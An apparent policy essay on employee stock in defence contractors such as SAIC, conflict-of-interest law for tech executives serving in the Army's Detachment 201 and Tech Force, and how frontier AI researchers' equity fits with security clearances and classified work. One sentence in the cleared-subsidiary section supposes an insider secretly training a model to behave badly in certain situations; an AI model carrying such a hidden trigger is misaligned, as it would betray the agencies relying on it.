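SAIC mostly sold research and technical services, which the government could judge as it judged other contractors' work. J. Robert Beyster, a physicist, started the company with $50,000 of his savings and two small contracts from the Los Alamos and Brookhaven laboratories, according to CLEO's *Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) (A, B)*. Its early work included studies of the effects of nuclear weapons.

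Beyster gave people stock for their contribution rather than their length of service. He told recruits that SAIC might be better than a large company but "won't be as good as starting a successful new venture". By the late 1990s, SAIC's 23,000 people controlled more than 90 percent of the stock, according to CLEO's *Own It, Grow It, Trade It*.

Staff needed a way to sell, and SAIC did not want to list. It set up its own brokerage, Bull, Inc., which usually held a trading day every quarter. Employees, directors, consultants and the company's retirement plans could buy. Everyone traded at one price, which the board based on a published formula:

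Price = E/W₁ + 5.66 × M × P/W

E is shareholders' equity (assets minus debts), and W₁ is the number of shares at the end of the last quarter. P is profit over the past four quarters, and W is the average number of shares over that time. M is a "market factor" that the board set to reflect stock market conditions.

Suppose SAIC had equity of $500 million, annual profit of $100 million and 100 million shares. With M at 2, a share would cost $5 plus $11.32, or $16.32. If similar listed companies became more expensive and the board raised M to 3, the price would rise to $21.98 even if nothing had changed at SAIC.

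M gave the board a lot of discretion, so an outside appraiser checked the price against similar companies. Beyster told Washington Technology in *SAIC's Beyster Takes Road Less Traveled* (2000) that the internet boom had made this comparison harder, because investors priced internet businesses so differently. He said SAIC listed Network Solutions, its internet subsidiary, separately for this reason. An accurate price also mattered to taxpayers. The government can reimburse shares at their value when awarded, so a high internal price could have increased what it paid for SAIC's stock bonuses.

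SAIC's employees had more certainty than SpaceX's staff had before SpaceX listed, because they knew the trading dates and how the board set the price. They still could not be sure of selling all their shares, since SAIC could buy the excess when there were too few buyers but was not obliged to. SAIC could also repurchase a departing employee's shares, but at the current price, whereas SpaceX's documents allowed the company to pay $0 for the shares of someone fired for cause.

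The system suited secret work in one respect, because limiting who could buy the stock largely kept foreign funds out. But employees could still trade on inside information. An engineer might know that a classified customer was about to cancel, while the formula would not reflect the loss until profits fell. She could sell at the old price before then, and the buyer who lost money might be a colleague.

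Long service paid well if the stock kept rising. *Employee Ownership Myth 1*, an article on the Beyster website, claims that someone who acquired stock half as fast as a colleague could catch up by staying five years longer. For someone with a long career, this is true only if the stock price grows about 15 percent a year, enough to double in five years. At 5 percent, five more years would not come close to making up the difference.

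### Why SAIC listed

The internal market became expensive for SAIC as long-serving staff built up large holdings. If employees offered $300 million of stock on a trading day and their colleagues wanted only $100 million, SAIC had to buy the other $200 million itself or leave some sellers waiting. SAIC went public so that employees could sell to outside investors, and so that it could use its cash and shares to expand and buy other companies. If a contractor copied SAIC's system today, President Trump's 2026 order could block it from buying its employees' stock if its work for the Pentagon fell behind.

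SAIC dropped "An Employee-Owned Company" as its public slogan in May 2005, after Beyster left, according to the University of Michigan Center for Entrepreneurship (2019). In October 2006 it sold 75 million shares at $15 each, raising about $1.1 billion. It also paid existing shareholders a special dividend of more than $2 billion, so much of the immediate benefit went to employees.

By 2012 SAIC had reduced its employee shareholders' stake and voting power, according to NCEO's *New CEO at SAIC* (2012). Beyster wrote in the second edition of *The SAIC Solution* that the change had badly harmed the company, its people and its profits. But he was defending a system he had built, and SAIC had other troubles. In 2012 it agreed to pay about $500 million over fraud on a New York City payroll project that began before the listing.

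### SAIC as an adviser

Employee ownership did not protect SAIC when its advice overlapped with its other business. In the 1990s, SAIC advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on rules for recycling slightly radioactive material. The Justice Department sued, alleging that SAIC had hidden its ties to companies that could profit from those rules. A jury found against SAIC in 2008, and the court ordered it to pay about $6.5 million. An appeals court threw out the fraud verdict in 2010 because of faulty jury instructions. The dispute was about SAIC's business relationships, so the government would have had the same complaint if SAIC's employees had owned no stock.

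Northrop Grumman faced a similar problem after buying TRW, because it built weapons and also owned TASC, which advised agencies that bought weapons. Congress tightened the conflict-of-interest rules in 2009, and Northrop sold TASC that year for $1.65 billion.

SAIC split in two in 2013, partly for the same reason. One company kept the SAIC name and much of the technical services work, while the other, Leidos, took most of the work on national security systems, health and engineering. Each could then bid for contracts that the other's business had ruled out. Shareholders, including employees, received stock in both companies. Someone who kept both stocks could still profit whichever company won a contract, but neither company controlled the other's advice.

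## Executives with company stock in the Army's Detachment 201

Ramo-Wooldridge and SAIC advised the government as companies. Since June 2025 the US Army has also taken advice from individual technology executives, making them part-time officers without asking them to give up their jobs or stock. Because they work for the government while in uniform, criminal conflict-of-interest law applies to them personally. Under that law they can keep their shares, but they can't take part in many of the decisions they know most about.

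### The first four officers

The U.S. Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025) named four men who would become lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve on 13 June. Shyam Sankar was Palantir's chief technology officer, and Andrew Bosworth was Meta's. Kevin Weil was OpenAI's chief product officer. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, was advising Thinking Machines Lab, an AI start-up.

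Career officers usually need more than a decade to reach that rank. The four received up to two weeks of training. They must serve at least 112 hours a year and can work remotely, according to The Next Web's *More Big Tech executives just became Army officers*. Army pay for this service is roughly $10,000 a year, and Sankar promised to give his to a soldiers' charity.

Their stock is worth far more than their Army pay. Sankar sold $367.9 million of Palantir shares in 2024 and reportedly still holds more than $200 million in stock and options. A 0.01% rise in Palantir's share price would add $20,000, twice his Army pay, to the value of $200 million of stock. Task & Purpose's *Army bringing in big tech executives as lieutenant colonels* reports that Bosworth received Meta stock awards between 2018 and 2023 that the company valued at over $75 million, and that Weil's OpenAI options could be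 worth several hundred million dollars if OpenAI listed.

An Army spokesman said at the outset that the officers would work on broad questions, such as how to recruit and train technologists, not on big purchases (Breaking Defense, *Palantir, Meta, OpenAI execs to commission into Army reserve, form ‘Detachment 201’*, 2025). Over the first year they advised on munitions supply chains, investment in the Army's own factories, and defences against drones. They also helped the Army plan how to place software developers in combat units.

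The Army does not appear to have said which clearances the executives hold. Officers generally have to qualify for at least a Secret clearance, but that requirement doesn't show what classified material they have received.

### Criticism and the Army's reply

Two weeks after the ceremony, Military.com published *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025). Its reporters spoke to nearly two dozen officials, analysts and congressional aides. Most liked the idea of putting technology experts in uniform, but nearly all had concerns about how the Army had done it. OpenAI had announced a $200 million defence contract within days of the ceremony. Nothing suggests that Weil's commission helped OpenAI win it, but several officials warned that competitors might suspect favouritism in future deals. An Army spokesman replied that the four were not making purchasing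 decisions.

MeriTalk reported that the Democracy Defenders Fund, a political group, asked the Pentagon's inspector general on 1 July to investigate, saying the officers might use their positions or nonpublic information to benefit their employers. Case Western Reserve University's *Tech execs join the Army. Critics say it's an ethical minefield* quotes Shannon French, an ethics professor at the university, who doubted the need for the programme. She attributed it less to military needs than to "tremendous AI hype" from the companies.

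The Army gave a fuller answer a year later, reported in DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026). A spokesman said the officers must recuse themselves from any matter affecting their financial interests. They file confidential financial disclosures and take ethics training every year, and lawyers review each task they receive. The law bars them from choosing vendors. The Army's chief technology officer, Alex Miller, said Sankar could not work on AI programmes at all as a reservist but had been "very helpful on talent management".

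Military.com's headline and the Army's reply could both be true. Sankar can stay out of Army decisions about Palantir while in uniform, then go back to Palantir and work on its next Army bid. Recusal also doesn't stop him from making contacts among senior officers. Because the disclosures are confidential, outsiders have to trust the Army's lawyers to spot each conflict.

The Army expanded the unit in June 2026, adding Dane Knecht of Cloudflare, Sam Pullara of the venture capital firm Sutter Hill Ventures and Serkan Piantino, a co-founder of Facebook's AI research group. By then Weil had left his post at OpenAI, according to the U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026). The Navy also wants to commission technology experts directly into its Reserve, Harper reported in November in *Navy's new innovation unit seen as key pipeline*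 (2026).

### What section 208 forbids

Section 208 of Title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime for federal officials to take a personal and substantial part in a "particular matter" that they know will directly and predictably affect their own finances. The finances of a spouse, a minor child or an outside employer count as the official's own. The maximum sentence is one year in prison, or five if the official broke the law wilfully.

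The rule on outside employers means that Sankar could sell every Palantir share he owns and still have a conflict, because Palantir employs him.

A particular matter is one that focuses on specific parties or on a small, identifiable group. The choice between Palantir and a rival is a particular matter, and a rule for companies that train frontier AI models most likely is too. Advice that the whole Army should train more programmers probably isn't, even if those programmers would later want Palantir's software.

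Senator Elizabeth Warren raised this gap when Michael Obadal, an Anduril employee nominated as the Army's second-ranking civilian, planned to keep his Anduril equity. She asked him to sell it and argued in *Letter from Senator Warren to Mike Obadal on Ethics Commitments* that recusal was not enough, partly because some Army work could affect Anduril without being a particular matter.

Regulations have long allowed an official to work on a matter involving a listed company while owning up to $15,000 of its stock, and they generally exempt diversified funds too. The $15,000 exemption does not cover shares in a private company, so even a small stake in a start-up can disqualify an official.

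Section 208 also applies to special government employees, whom the government appoints for no more than 130 days in any 365. Reserve officers qualify while on active duty solely for training. If they volunteer for more than 130 days of extended active duty, the law treats them as regular officers. The minimum service in Detachment 201 equals 14 eight-hour days, so its members are probably special government employees.

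As special government employees, the executives are exempt from Section 209, which bars federal employees from taking outside pay for their government work. Palantir and Meta can therefore keep paying them.

The official who appoints someone can waive section 208 in writing, but only beforehand and only if the financial interest is too small to be likely to affect the person's work. In 2025 the White House gave waivers to David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was advising President Trump part-time on AI and cryptocurrency. A second kind of waiver is available when an agency decides that its need for someone's expertise outweighs the conflict, but it covers special government employees on formal advisory committees, so it would not normally help an Army officer. An officer with $200 million in a contractor's stock would need the first kind, and the Army would struggle to call that holding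 insubstantial.

### A researcher who resigns to join the government

Suppose Nadia works for a large publicly traded AI company and has $5 million in vested stock and $5 million in unvested stock. She resigns to take a permanent federal job evaluating AI models, including her old employer's.

Nadia forfeits the unvested $5 million when she leaves. The agency would almost certainly require her to sell the rest because she could not do the job while she owned it, though Section 208 itself does not order a sale. Todd Blanche, the deputy attorney general, had 90 days from his confirmation in March 2025 to sell his digital assets, and he promised to stay out of matters affecting them until then, according to Campaign Legal Center (2026). Even after selling, Nadia would generally need permission to work on matters involving her old employer during her first year.

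Her vested shares were worth $1 million when she received them and paid income tax on them, so selling them would produce a gain of $4 million. At the top federal rate of 23.8 percent, which includes a 3.8 percent tax on investment income, she would owe $952,000.

A certificate of divestiture lets her defer that tax. Under section 1043 of Title 26, the Office of Government Ethics can issue one if she needs to sell in order to comply with conflict-of-interest rules. She must get it before selling. She then has 60 days to put the money into Treasury securities or approved diversified funds, and the tax works as follows:

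Gain taxed now = sale proceeds − amount reinvested (up to the total gain)

Tax cost of the new investment = amount reinvested − gain deferred

If Nadia reinvests all $5 million, she owes nothing now. Her cost for the new funds, for tax purposes, is $1 million, so if she later sells them for $6 million, she will owe $1.19 million on the $5 million gain at the same rate. If she reinvests only $4.5 million and spends the rest on a house, she owes $119,000 now and defers the remaining $833,000.

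The deferral works like an interest-free loan. If she earned 5 percent a year on the $952,000 for four years, she would make about $205,000 before tax. That is much less than the $5 million she forfeited, and she also gives up any later rise in her old company's shares.

Nadia's employer could try to make up for the forfeited stock. In *Crandon v. United States* (1990), the Supreme Court held that section 209 did not forbid payments Boeing had made to employees before they entered government service. But if Nadia's company made her a special payment of $5 million after learning of her new job, she would owe about $1.85 million in income tax, which a certificate cannot defer. Ethics rules would also generally keep her off matters involving the company for two years instead of one.

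At a private company, she might be unable to sell her vested shares before the deadline, though the agency might let her stay recused until the next tender offer. A certificate would not solve this, because it only changes the tax on a sale.

Special government employees cannot get these certificates. A Detachment 201 officer who sold stock to avoid a conflict would owe the tax as usual.

### Keeping stock in the US Tech Force

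The US Tech Force lets some people work for the government full-time without resigning from their companies. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, announced it in December 2025 and aimed to recruit about 1,000 technologists for two-year terms, most of them early in their careers but some of them managers on leave from technology companies. Participants earn $150,000 to $200,000 from the agency they join, and the managers do not have to sell their stock, according to Defense One's *After shedding thousands of feds, Trump admin's new 'Tech Force'* (2025). OPM named 29 partner companies at the launch, including OpenAI, xAI, Palantir and Anduril.

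Unvested stock was the main legal obstacle. If a manager's RSUs vested during government service, prosecutors might treat them as outside pay for that service, which section 209 forbids. In *Pounding the Rock at OPM*, OPM director Kupor (2026) wrote that nearly anyone the programme wanted would have substantial deferred pay and that making them forfeit it would be "unworkable".

The Justice Department's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026) largely removed the obstacle in March. It concluded that RSUs may generally keep vesting during unpaid leave if the company awarded them for earlier work and set the vesting schedule in advance. The test is whether there is an "intentional, direct link" between the payment and the government service. To avoid such a link, a company should treat leave for government work like comparable leave for other jobs. It should also make any discretionary stock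 awards before it decides whom to nominate, since a generous grant just afterwards could look like a reward for the government service.

Suppose Nadia takes a year's leave instead of resigning, and her unvested stock vests in ten equal quarterly parts. She receives $2 million of it while in government and can earn the other $3 million after she returns. But she can't evaluate her employer's models, even if she sells her shares, because she is still an employee.

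| | Resigns for a permanent post | Takes a year's leave through Tech Force | Serves part-time as a special government employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million vested | Sells it and can defer $952,000 in tax | Can keep it | Can keep it, but cannot defer tax if she sells |
| $5 million unvested | Forfeits it | $2 million vests during the year and the rest can vest later | Keeps vesting if she stays at the company |
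| Evaluating her company's models | Usually after a year, or sooner with permission | Not without a waiver | Not without a waiver |

Richard Painter, a White House ethics lawyer under President George W. Bush, objected to letting people advise the government on AI while they own AI stock. He told Nextgov/FCW that in his time this "would have been a no-go" (*DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists*, 2026). OPM answers that participants will work on separate technical projects and will not make policy. That defence is reasonable for someone modernising a tax database, but it would be much weaker for a frontier researcher hired to advise the government on frontier AI. OPM had asked the Justice Department to assume that recusal would work in practice, so the department did not test whether it would.

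The opinion binds the executive branch but not the courts, and it covers only a large listed company with varied customers. The Justice Department said there could be a problem if a federal contract provided much of the company's revenue, which might be the case at Anduril. The department expressly left out executives' more complicated pay and RSUs from start-ups. So an OpenAI researcher who joined through a partner company might still not know whether the opinion protected her stock, especially if her RSUs also required a stock market listing to vest.

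In June 2026 the Pentagon began War Force, its own recruitment drive within the programme (Graham, 2026, *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ initiative to onboard tech talent*). FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) reported that Tech Force had about 500 engineers by mid-November, half its initial goal. OPM had expected mainly the 100 or so managers to use the stock ruling, so the shortfall is weak evidence of whether letting people keep unvested shares brings them into government.

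## Stock pay and classified work at frontier AI companies

An OpenAI researcher who joined the government through Tech Force could not be sure of keeping her unvested stock. She would face less legal risk if she did the classified work as an OpenAI employee, as engineers do at Palantir and SpaceX. But AI researchers usually hold much more stock than cleared engineers do, and its value depends on selling models that the government might want to keep secret. Many AI researchers also could not get a clearance because they are not US citizens.

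### What AI researchers earn

OpenAI's stock pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across about 4,000 people, according to Wall Street Journal figures reported in Fortune (2026). That is about ten times Palantir's average that year. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee*, OpenAI's total stock pay equaled 46.2 percent of its revenue, compared with an average of about 6 percent at 18 other technology companies.

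Staff outside the United States earn similar sums. OpenAI's UK arm spent £258 million on an average of 110 employees in 2025, mostly in salaries and share awards (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*).

A few researchers have received far larger offers. In 2025 the New York Times reported that Meta had offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, about $250 million over four years. The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had made Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, an offer that could have been worth $1.5 billion over six years, though Meta disputed that description. Tulloch turned the offer down but joined Meta a few months later.

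| Group | Amount per year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI employees, 2025 | $1.5 million on average | Stock only |
| OpenAI's UK employees, 2025 | £2.3 million on average | All staff costs |
| Palantir employees, 2025 | $154,000 on average | Stock only |
| Cleared workers in a 2025 survey by the job board ClearanceJobs | Just under $120,000 on average | Total pay |
| Top of the main civil service scale, 2025 | $195,200 | Salary |
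| Most senior federal scientists, 2025 | Up to $225,700 | Salary |

A federal scientist on the highest of these salaries would have to work more than six years to earn what the average OpenAI employee received in stock in one year. The government's $695,000 cap on reimbursable pay would cover only about 1 percent of one year of Deitke's reported offer.

### Turning the shares into cash

OpenAI's staff have already sold a lot of stock. 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026) lists a $1.5 billion sale in 2024, a $6.6 billion sale in October 2025 and one of about $7 billion in August 2026. The company's valuation rose from $500 billion to $852 billion between the last two sales.

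Outside investors such as Thrive Capital and SoftBank bought the shares in earlier sales, but in August OpenAI bought them itself. A defence contractor might not always be able to do that. If OpenAI had accepted the buyback terms that President Trump wants in future Pentagon contracts, and had then fallen behind on its work, it might have had to cancel the August sale or find outside buyers.

Anthropic's employees were less eager to sell. In a sale early in 2026, they offered less stock than the $5 billion to $6 billion that investors reportedly wanted, perhaps because they expected a better price after a listing. Those who waited did well, as investors valued the company at roughly $350 billion that February and at $1.5 trillion when it listed in November. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) reports that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out $14 billion by June.

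Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October. On 18 November it priced its offering of 980 million shares at $83 each, and existing holders sold only about 24 million of them (Anthropic, 2026). Cameron (2026) reports in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* that employees held about 1.8 billion options with an average exercise price of $2.91, and more than 1.1 billion other stock awards. At $83 a share, the options had a paper gain of about $144 billion and the other awards were worth about $91 billion.

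In *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth*, Fore (2026) gives a similar total of $232 billion, or an average of roughly $44 million for each of 5,300 employees. A typical employee has much less. Cameron cites an estimate that up to 2,800 people have more than $10 million, which suggests the median employee has about that much.

Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent of their stock on the first trading day, and another 35 percent after Anthropic reports its results for 2026. An employee with $10 million of eligible stock could have raised about $1 million on the first day. That might make her more willing to accept a government salary, because she would no longer need higher pay. But if most of her stock had not vested, she would still lose a large sum by resigning.

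### Classified work so far

AI models already run on classified networks, but this is weak evidence of how many researchers hold clearances. A cleared contractor can host a model without letting the developer's staff see how agencies use it. Anthropic started this way in November 2024, when Palantir and Amazon's cloud business offered its Claude models to defence and intelligence agencies on a system approved for Secret data. In June 2025 Anthropic released Claude Gov, a set of models for agencies that handle classified information.

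OpenAI put a model on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, in 2025. In February 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks. It said cleared OpenAI engineers would help the government and cleared safety researchers would stay involved. Since nearly all of OpenAI's staff receive stock, some of its shareholders are presumably doing classified work already.

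xAI advertised support from cleared engineers when it launched a government service in July 2025, and it reached its own agreement on classified use in February 2026.

Most of these cleared employees seem to install, adapt and test models for agencies, much as Palantir's engineers do with its software. It is harder to find evidence of cleared staff training a frontier model inside a secret programme, as they would under the proposals for a national project. The government does not publish a list of cleared companies, so outsiders cannot easily check each AI company's level of facility clearance. In July 2026, Gekker and colleagues still thought that AI companies needed the government's help to get a facility clearance.

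### SpaceX's purchase of xAI

SpaceX, a contractor that already had a facility clearance, acquired the frontier AI company xAI, effective 2 February 2026. The deal reportedly valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion. Elon Musk controlled both companies.

xAI's investors received 0.1433 SpaceX shares for each xAI share, and some executives could choose $75.46 in cash instead, according to a source who spoke to Wang, in *SpaceX, xAI set share exchange ratio at 0.1433, source says*. These two figures imply a price of $526.59 for a SpaceX share, or $105.32 after the five-for-one split in May.

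Suppose an xAI researcher, Omar, owned 10,000 shares. He received 1,433 SpaceX shares, which became 7,165 after the split.

| Date in 2026 | SpaceX share price | Value of Omar's shares |
|---|---|---|
| February (purchase) | $105.32 | $755,000 |
| June (listing) | $135.00 | $967,000 |
| June (high) | $226.00 | $1.62 million |
| 5 August | $108.27 | $776,000 |

If Omar was under the same lock-up as SpaceX's ordinary employees, he could not sell any of these shares at the June high. By early August he was only about 3 percent better off than an executive with the same holding who had taken cash in February.

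Omar did gain a stake in a more established business. A few days after the purchase, Bloomberg's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) described xAI as having billions of dollars of debt and little revenue, much of which came from Musk's other companies. Even if xAI's models sold badly, Omar's shares could rise because of SpaceX's rockets and satellites.

SpaceX's engineers took on the opposite risk. xAI's former owners received a fifth of the combined company, so every existing SpaceX holder's percentage fell by a fifth. If xAI was really worth $250 billion, the engineers lost nothing. If it was worth only half that, each SpaceX share lost 10 percent of its value, or $10.53. Lena, the SpaceX engineer with options from 2022, had 9,230 left at the time, so she would have lost about $97,000. If xAI was worth $500 billion, she would have gained about $194,000. She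 had no vote on the deal, because SpaceX gave its employees nonvoting shares.

The purchase did not automatically give anyone at xAI a security clearance. A subsidiary normally needs its own facility clearance, and each researcher still needs a personnel clearance. But SpaceX already has secure buildings, experienced security officers and customers who can sponsor new work, all of which a stand-alone AI start-up would have to find.

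The purchase also made xAI's foreign investors shareholders in SpaceX. Humain, an AI company backed by the Saudi state, said its $3 billion investment in xAI had become SpaceX stock. That stake is about a quarter of one percent of the combined company, roughly a fifth of the percentage it represented in xAI. It is far below the threshold for disclosure on Form 328 unless it makes up a large part of one class of stock. Merging a start-up into a big contractor can therefore make the start-up's foreign ownership look less significant even if no investor sells a share.

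SpaceX stock didn't keep everyone at xAI. Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* reports that after a series of departures, Musk wrote in March that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up." An investor group complained that SpaceX's filing left this out and didn't discuss whether xAI had lost value. The departures suggest that a cleared company could buy an AI laboratory and soon lose many of the people it had paid for, but they don't prove that the stock was a weak incentive, because people may have left over Musk, the workload or better offers.

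### Researchers who cannot get a clearance

MacroPolo, a research group at the Paulson Institute, found that 38 percent of leading AI researchers at US institutions in 2022 had taken their first degrees in China and 37 percent in the United States. Some of those who studied abroad have since become citizens, so these figures overstate the number who are ineligible for a clearance. They are still broadly consistent with the senior researcher's statement to Harris and Harris that well over half of frontier researchers were born abroad.

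A limited access authorisation would not let a foreign researcher see Top Secret information. Naturalisation is slow because most immigrants must hold a green card for five years before they can apply, and researchers from China and India may wait many years to get one.

Suppose an AI company has 1,000 researchers, of whom 450 are US citizens. If 400 of the citizens apply for clearances and 360 get them, the company has to keep 640 researchers away from the classified work. It needs separate computers, meeting rooms and code for the 360 with clearances. An uncleared researcher from Shanghai might invent a training method that the cleared team uses, but she would not be allowed to see how well it worked on a classified model. If the cleared team improved the method, it might be unable to tell her how.

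At Palantir, Tom could write hospital software without knowing anything about Ruth's intelligence programme. Frontier researchers depend more on one another because many of them work on different parts of the same model. Separating them in this way would therefore probably slow down both teams.

A company could not legally refuse to hire all foreigners, because US law generally forbids employers to discriminate by citizenship against citizens, refugees and most permanent residents unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. The Justice Department sued SpaceX in 2023, alleging that it had wrongly discouraged refugees and people with asylum from applying for jobs, but dropped the case in 2025. An AI company could reserve its classified jobs for citizens, but it would struggle to justify the same rule for staff who worked only on its public chatbot.

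Both groups could hold the same stock. This would give the Shanghai researcher a financial reason to stay, but it would not make up for losing access to the company's best model. A rival that did no classified work could give her access to its own best model and match her unvested shares.

### Keeping the strongest models secret

Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*), or about $67 billion a year at that rate. Its $1.5 trillion valuation is about 22 times that annual figure, so investors expect sales to keep growing.

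Suppose the government required the company to keep its best models secret, and customers could buy only older ones. If revenue leveled off at $67 billion and investors valued the company at eight times its revenue, its shares would fall from $83 to about $30. An early employee with options to buy shares at $2.91 would still have a gain of about $27 on each, but a researcher who had just received shares at $83 would lose 64 percent of their value.

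Revenue might also fall, because customers could switch to a rival's newer model. If the company lost half its sales, the government would have to pay it almost $34 billion a year to replace the lost revenue, which is more than NASA's budget. The company would still have to pay for its computers. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, about six times its cash.

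Shareholders would lose less if the company chose to keep a model for internal use than if the model were classified. The company could use the model to write software, run experiments or help train a cheaper model for sale. Mowshowitz describes using AI to speed up AI research as the core of Anthropic's business plan. A classified model would be much less useful commercially, since the company usually could not use what it learned from the model in an unclassified product.

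A partial solution would be to declassify each model after a year or two and let the company sell it. Researchers would want to know the dates before joining, because a model that was the best in the world when they trained it might be worth little by the time the company could sell it.

Secret models would also make it harder for researchers to sell shares legally. The discovery that a secret model can replace most programmers could be worth hundreds of billions of dollars to an AI company, so everyone who knew would face the same insider-trading problem as Palantir's cleared staff.

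### OpenAI's dispute over vested equity

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI was asking departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it and to keep the agreements themselves secret. Anyone who refused could lose vested equity, which was then a right to a share of future profits. Other documents let OpenAI exclude former staff from its tender offers.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, left OpenAI that April because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. He refused to sign, though he expected to lose equity worth about $1.7 million, which he said was at least 85 percent of his family's wealth.

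OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the provision. Vox then published company documents with similar terms and his signature. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and Kokotajlo kept his. The company also released former employees from their promises not to criticise it, except where the promise was mutual.

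In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a public letter asking AI companies to give up such agreements. OpenAI also changed its rules that month so that former staff could sell on the same terms as current staff. Both current and former staff took part in the August 2026 buyback, according to 金融界.

The outcome is encouraging, but it depended on people being able to give documents to reporters. If the dispute had concerned a secret programme, Kokotajlo could have published the exit agreement but not the safety problem that worried him. SpaceX's stock terms could discourage its cleared engineers from speaking up in much the same way. An AI company would be safest removing such terms before it applies for a clearance.

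Stock can discourage criticism even when a company makes no threats. Suppose a researcher with $44 million of Anthropic shares reports a flaw that delays a new model, and the share price falls by 5 percent. She loses $2.2 million. A scientist at a national laboratory could make the same report without such a loss, because the laboratory has no shares. But a researcher who has already sold $10 million of stock can afford to be fired, so regular stock sales might make some people more willing to speak up.

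### The Pentagon's action against Anthropic

In February 2026 the Trump administration designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. The company had sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The administration made two designations under separate laws. Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026) reports that a California judge ruled in August that one was "unlawful retaliation". An appeals court in Washington upheld the other on 25 September by two votes to one, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' work for it. Anthropic was considering a further challenge, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government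 can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

Investors still valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion two months later. Its contract with the Pentagon was worth $200 million, or about 1 percent of its revenue in the third quarter alone. A company that worked only on a classified project would have no private customers, so a similar decision could make its stock almost worthless.

Close ties to the government can also put off other customers. SpaceX warns that foreign governments and businesses may avoid it if they see it as aligned with the US military, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk* (2026). An AI company that sells to foreign banks and hospitals could lose more from that reputation than SpaceX, which has few competitors.

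### Clearing part of an existing company

The simplest way for researchers to keep their stock is for the AI company to get a facility clearance, along with security clearances for some of its staff. Those staff would work in a secure area but keep the same employer, job grades and share awards. A researcher could spend two years there and then return to commercial work without resigning, although she could never bring classified information into that work.

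The government would have to examine the whole company's owners and leaders. SoftBank, a Japanese company, held about 11 percent of OpenAI at the end of 2025, so OpenAI would have to disclose the stake on Form 328. Because Japan is an ally and SoftBank does not control the board, a modest remedy would probably be enough.

Anthropic's structure raises less familiar questions. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the board. A company owned by the founders has 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A foreign fund could therefore buy a lot of Anthropic stock without gaining control, but officials would want to look closely at the trustees.

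Anthropic also planned to give its employees Class E shares, which carry votes on a few matters but no claim on profits. If Chinese citizens on the staff together held 5 percent of the Class E shares, Anthropic might have to report their holding on Form 328, even though the shares are worth no money. Mowshowitz writes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, so the votes have some importance, though officials might not regard the holding as a serious risk.

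### Setting up a cleared subsidiary

The AI company could instead put the classified work in a separate subsidiary, as Palantir has done with some of its government contracts. The subsidiary would hold the facility clearance. The parent would need a clearance at the same level or have to formally exclude itself from access to the subsidiary's classified information. Cleared researchers would work for the subsidiary but receive shares in the parent, so they would still benefit if the commercial business grew.

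| | Clearing part of the company | Cleared subsidiary |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | Stays the same | Changes to the subsidiary |
| Stock | The company's shares | The parent's shares |
| Foreign directors | The company must exclude them or agree on other protection | They can stay on the parent's board if the parent is excluded |
| Foreign researchers | Work beside cleared colleagues, outside the secure area | Stay with the parent |
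| Returning to commercial work | An internal transfer | A new job with the parent, unless the company guarantees a return |

The subsidiary offers a clearer separation, but it would depend on the parent for each new model, which it would then adapt using classified data. It could not send the improvements back to the parent. To train a frontier model from scratch, the subsidiary would need its own supply of chips and many of the parent's best researchers.

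This arrangement also fails to protect the model before it reaches the subsidiary. Someone at the parent could steal the model, or secretly train it to behave badly in certain situations, without entering a classified building. An AI company's most sensitive product may be the model that hundreds of uncleared people have trained, whereas a satellite company can keep its most sensitive sensor in a secure room from the start of its design. Gekker and colleagues' proposal for tailored background checks deals with this problem better than a subsidiary does, because the checks could cover foreign researchers at the parent.

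A company could give the subsidiary its own stock so that researchers profit directly from the secret work, but that stock would be very hard to value because an appraiser would need a clearance and outside buyers could not inspect the business. A sudden rise in the share price could also reveal a breakthrough. Shares in the parent reward the secret work less directly, but employees can sell them.

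### Pay and promotion behind closed doors

Cleared researchers could fall behind in stock pay even if they kept all their stock, because frontier companies give employees new awards as they advance, and a manager without a clearance cannot judge a secret project.

Suppose two researchers, Ines and Paul, each receive $1 million of new stock a year. Paul works on a commercial model and is promoted after two and four years, and each promotion raises his annual award by 30 percent. Over six years he receives $7.98 million. Ines does equally good work on a classified model, but nobody on the promotion committee can read about it, so she is not promoted and receives $6 million. The difference grows if the share price rises.

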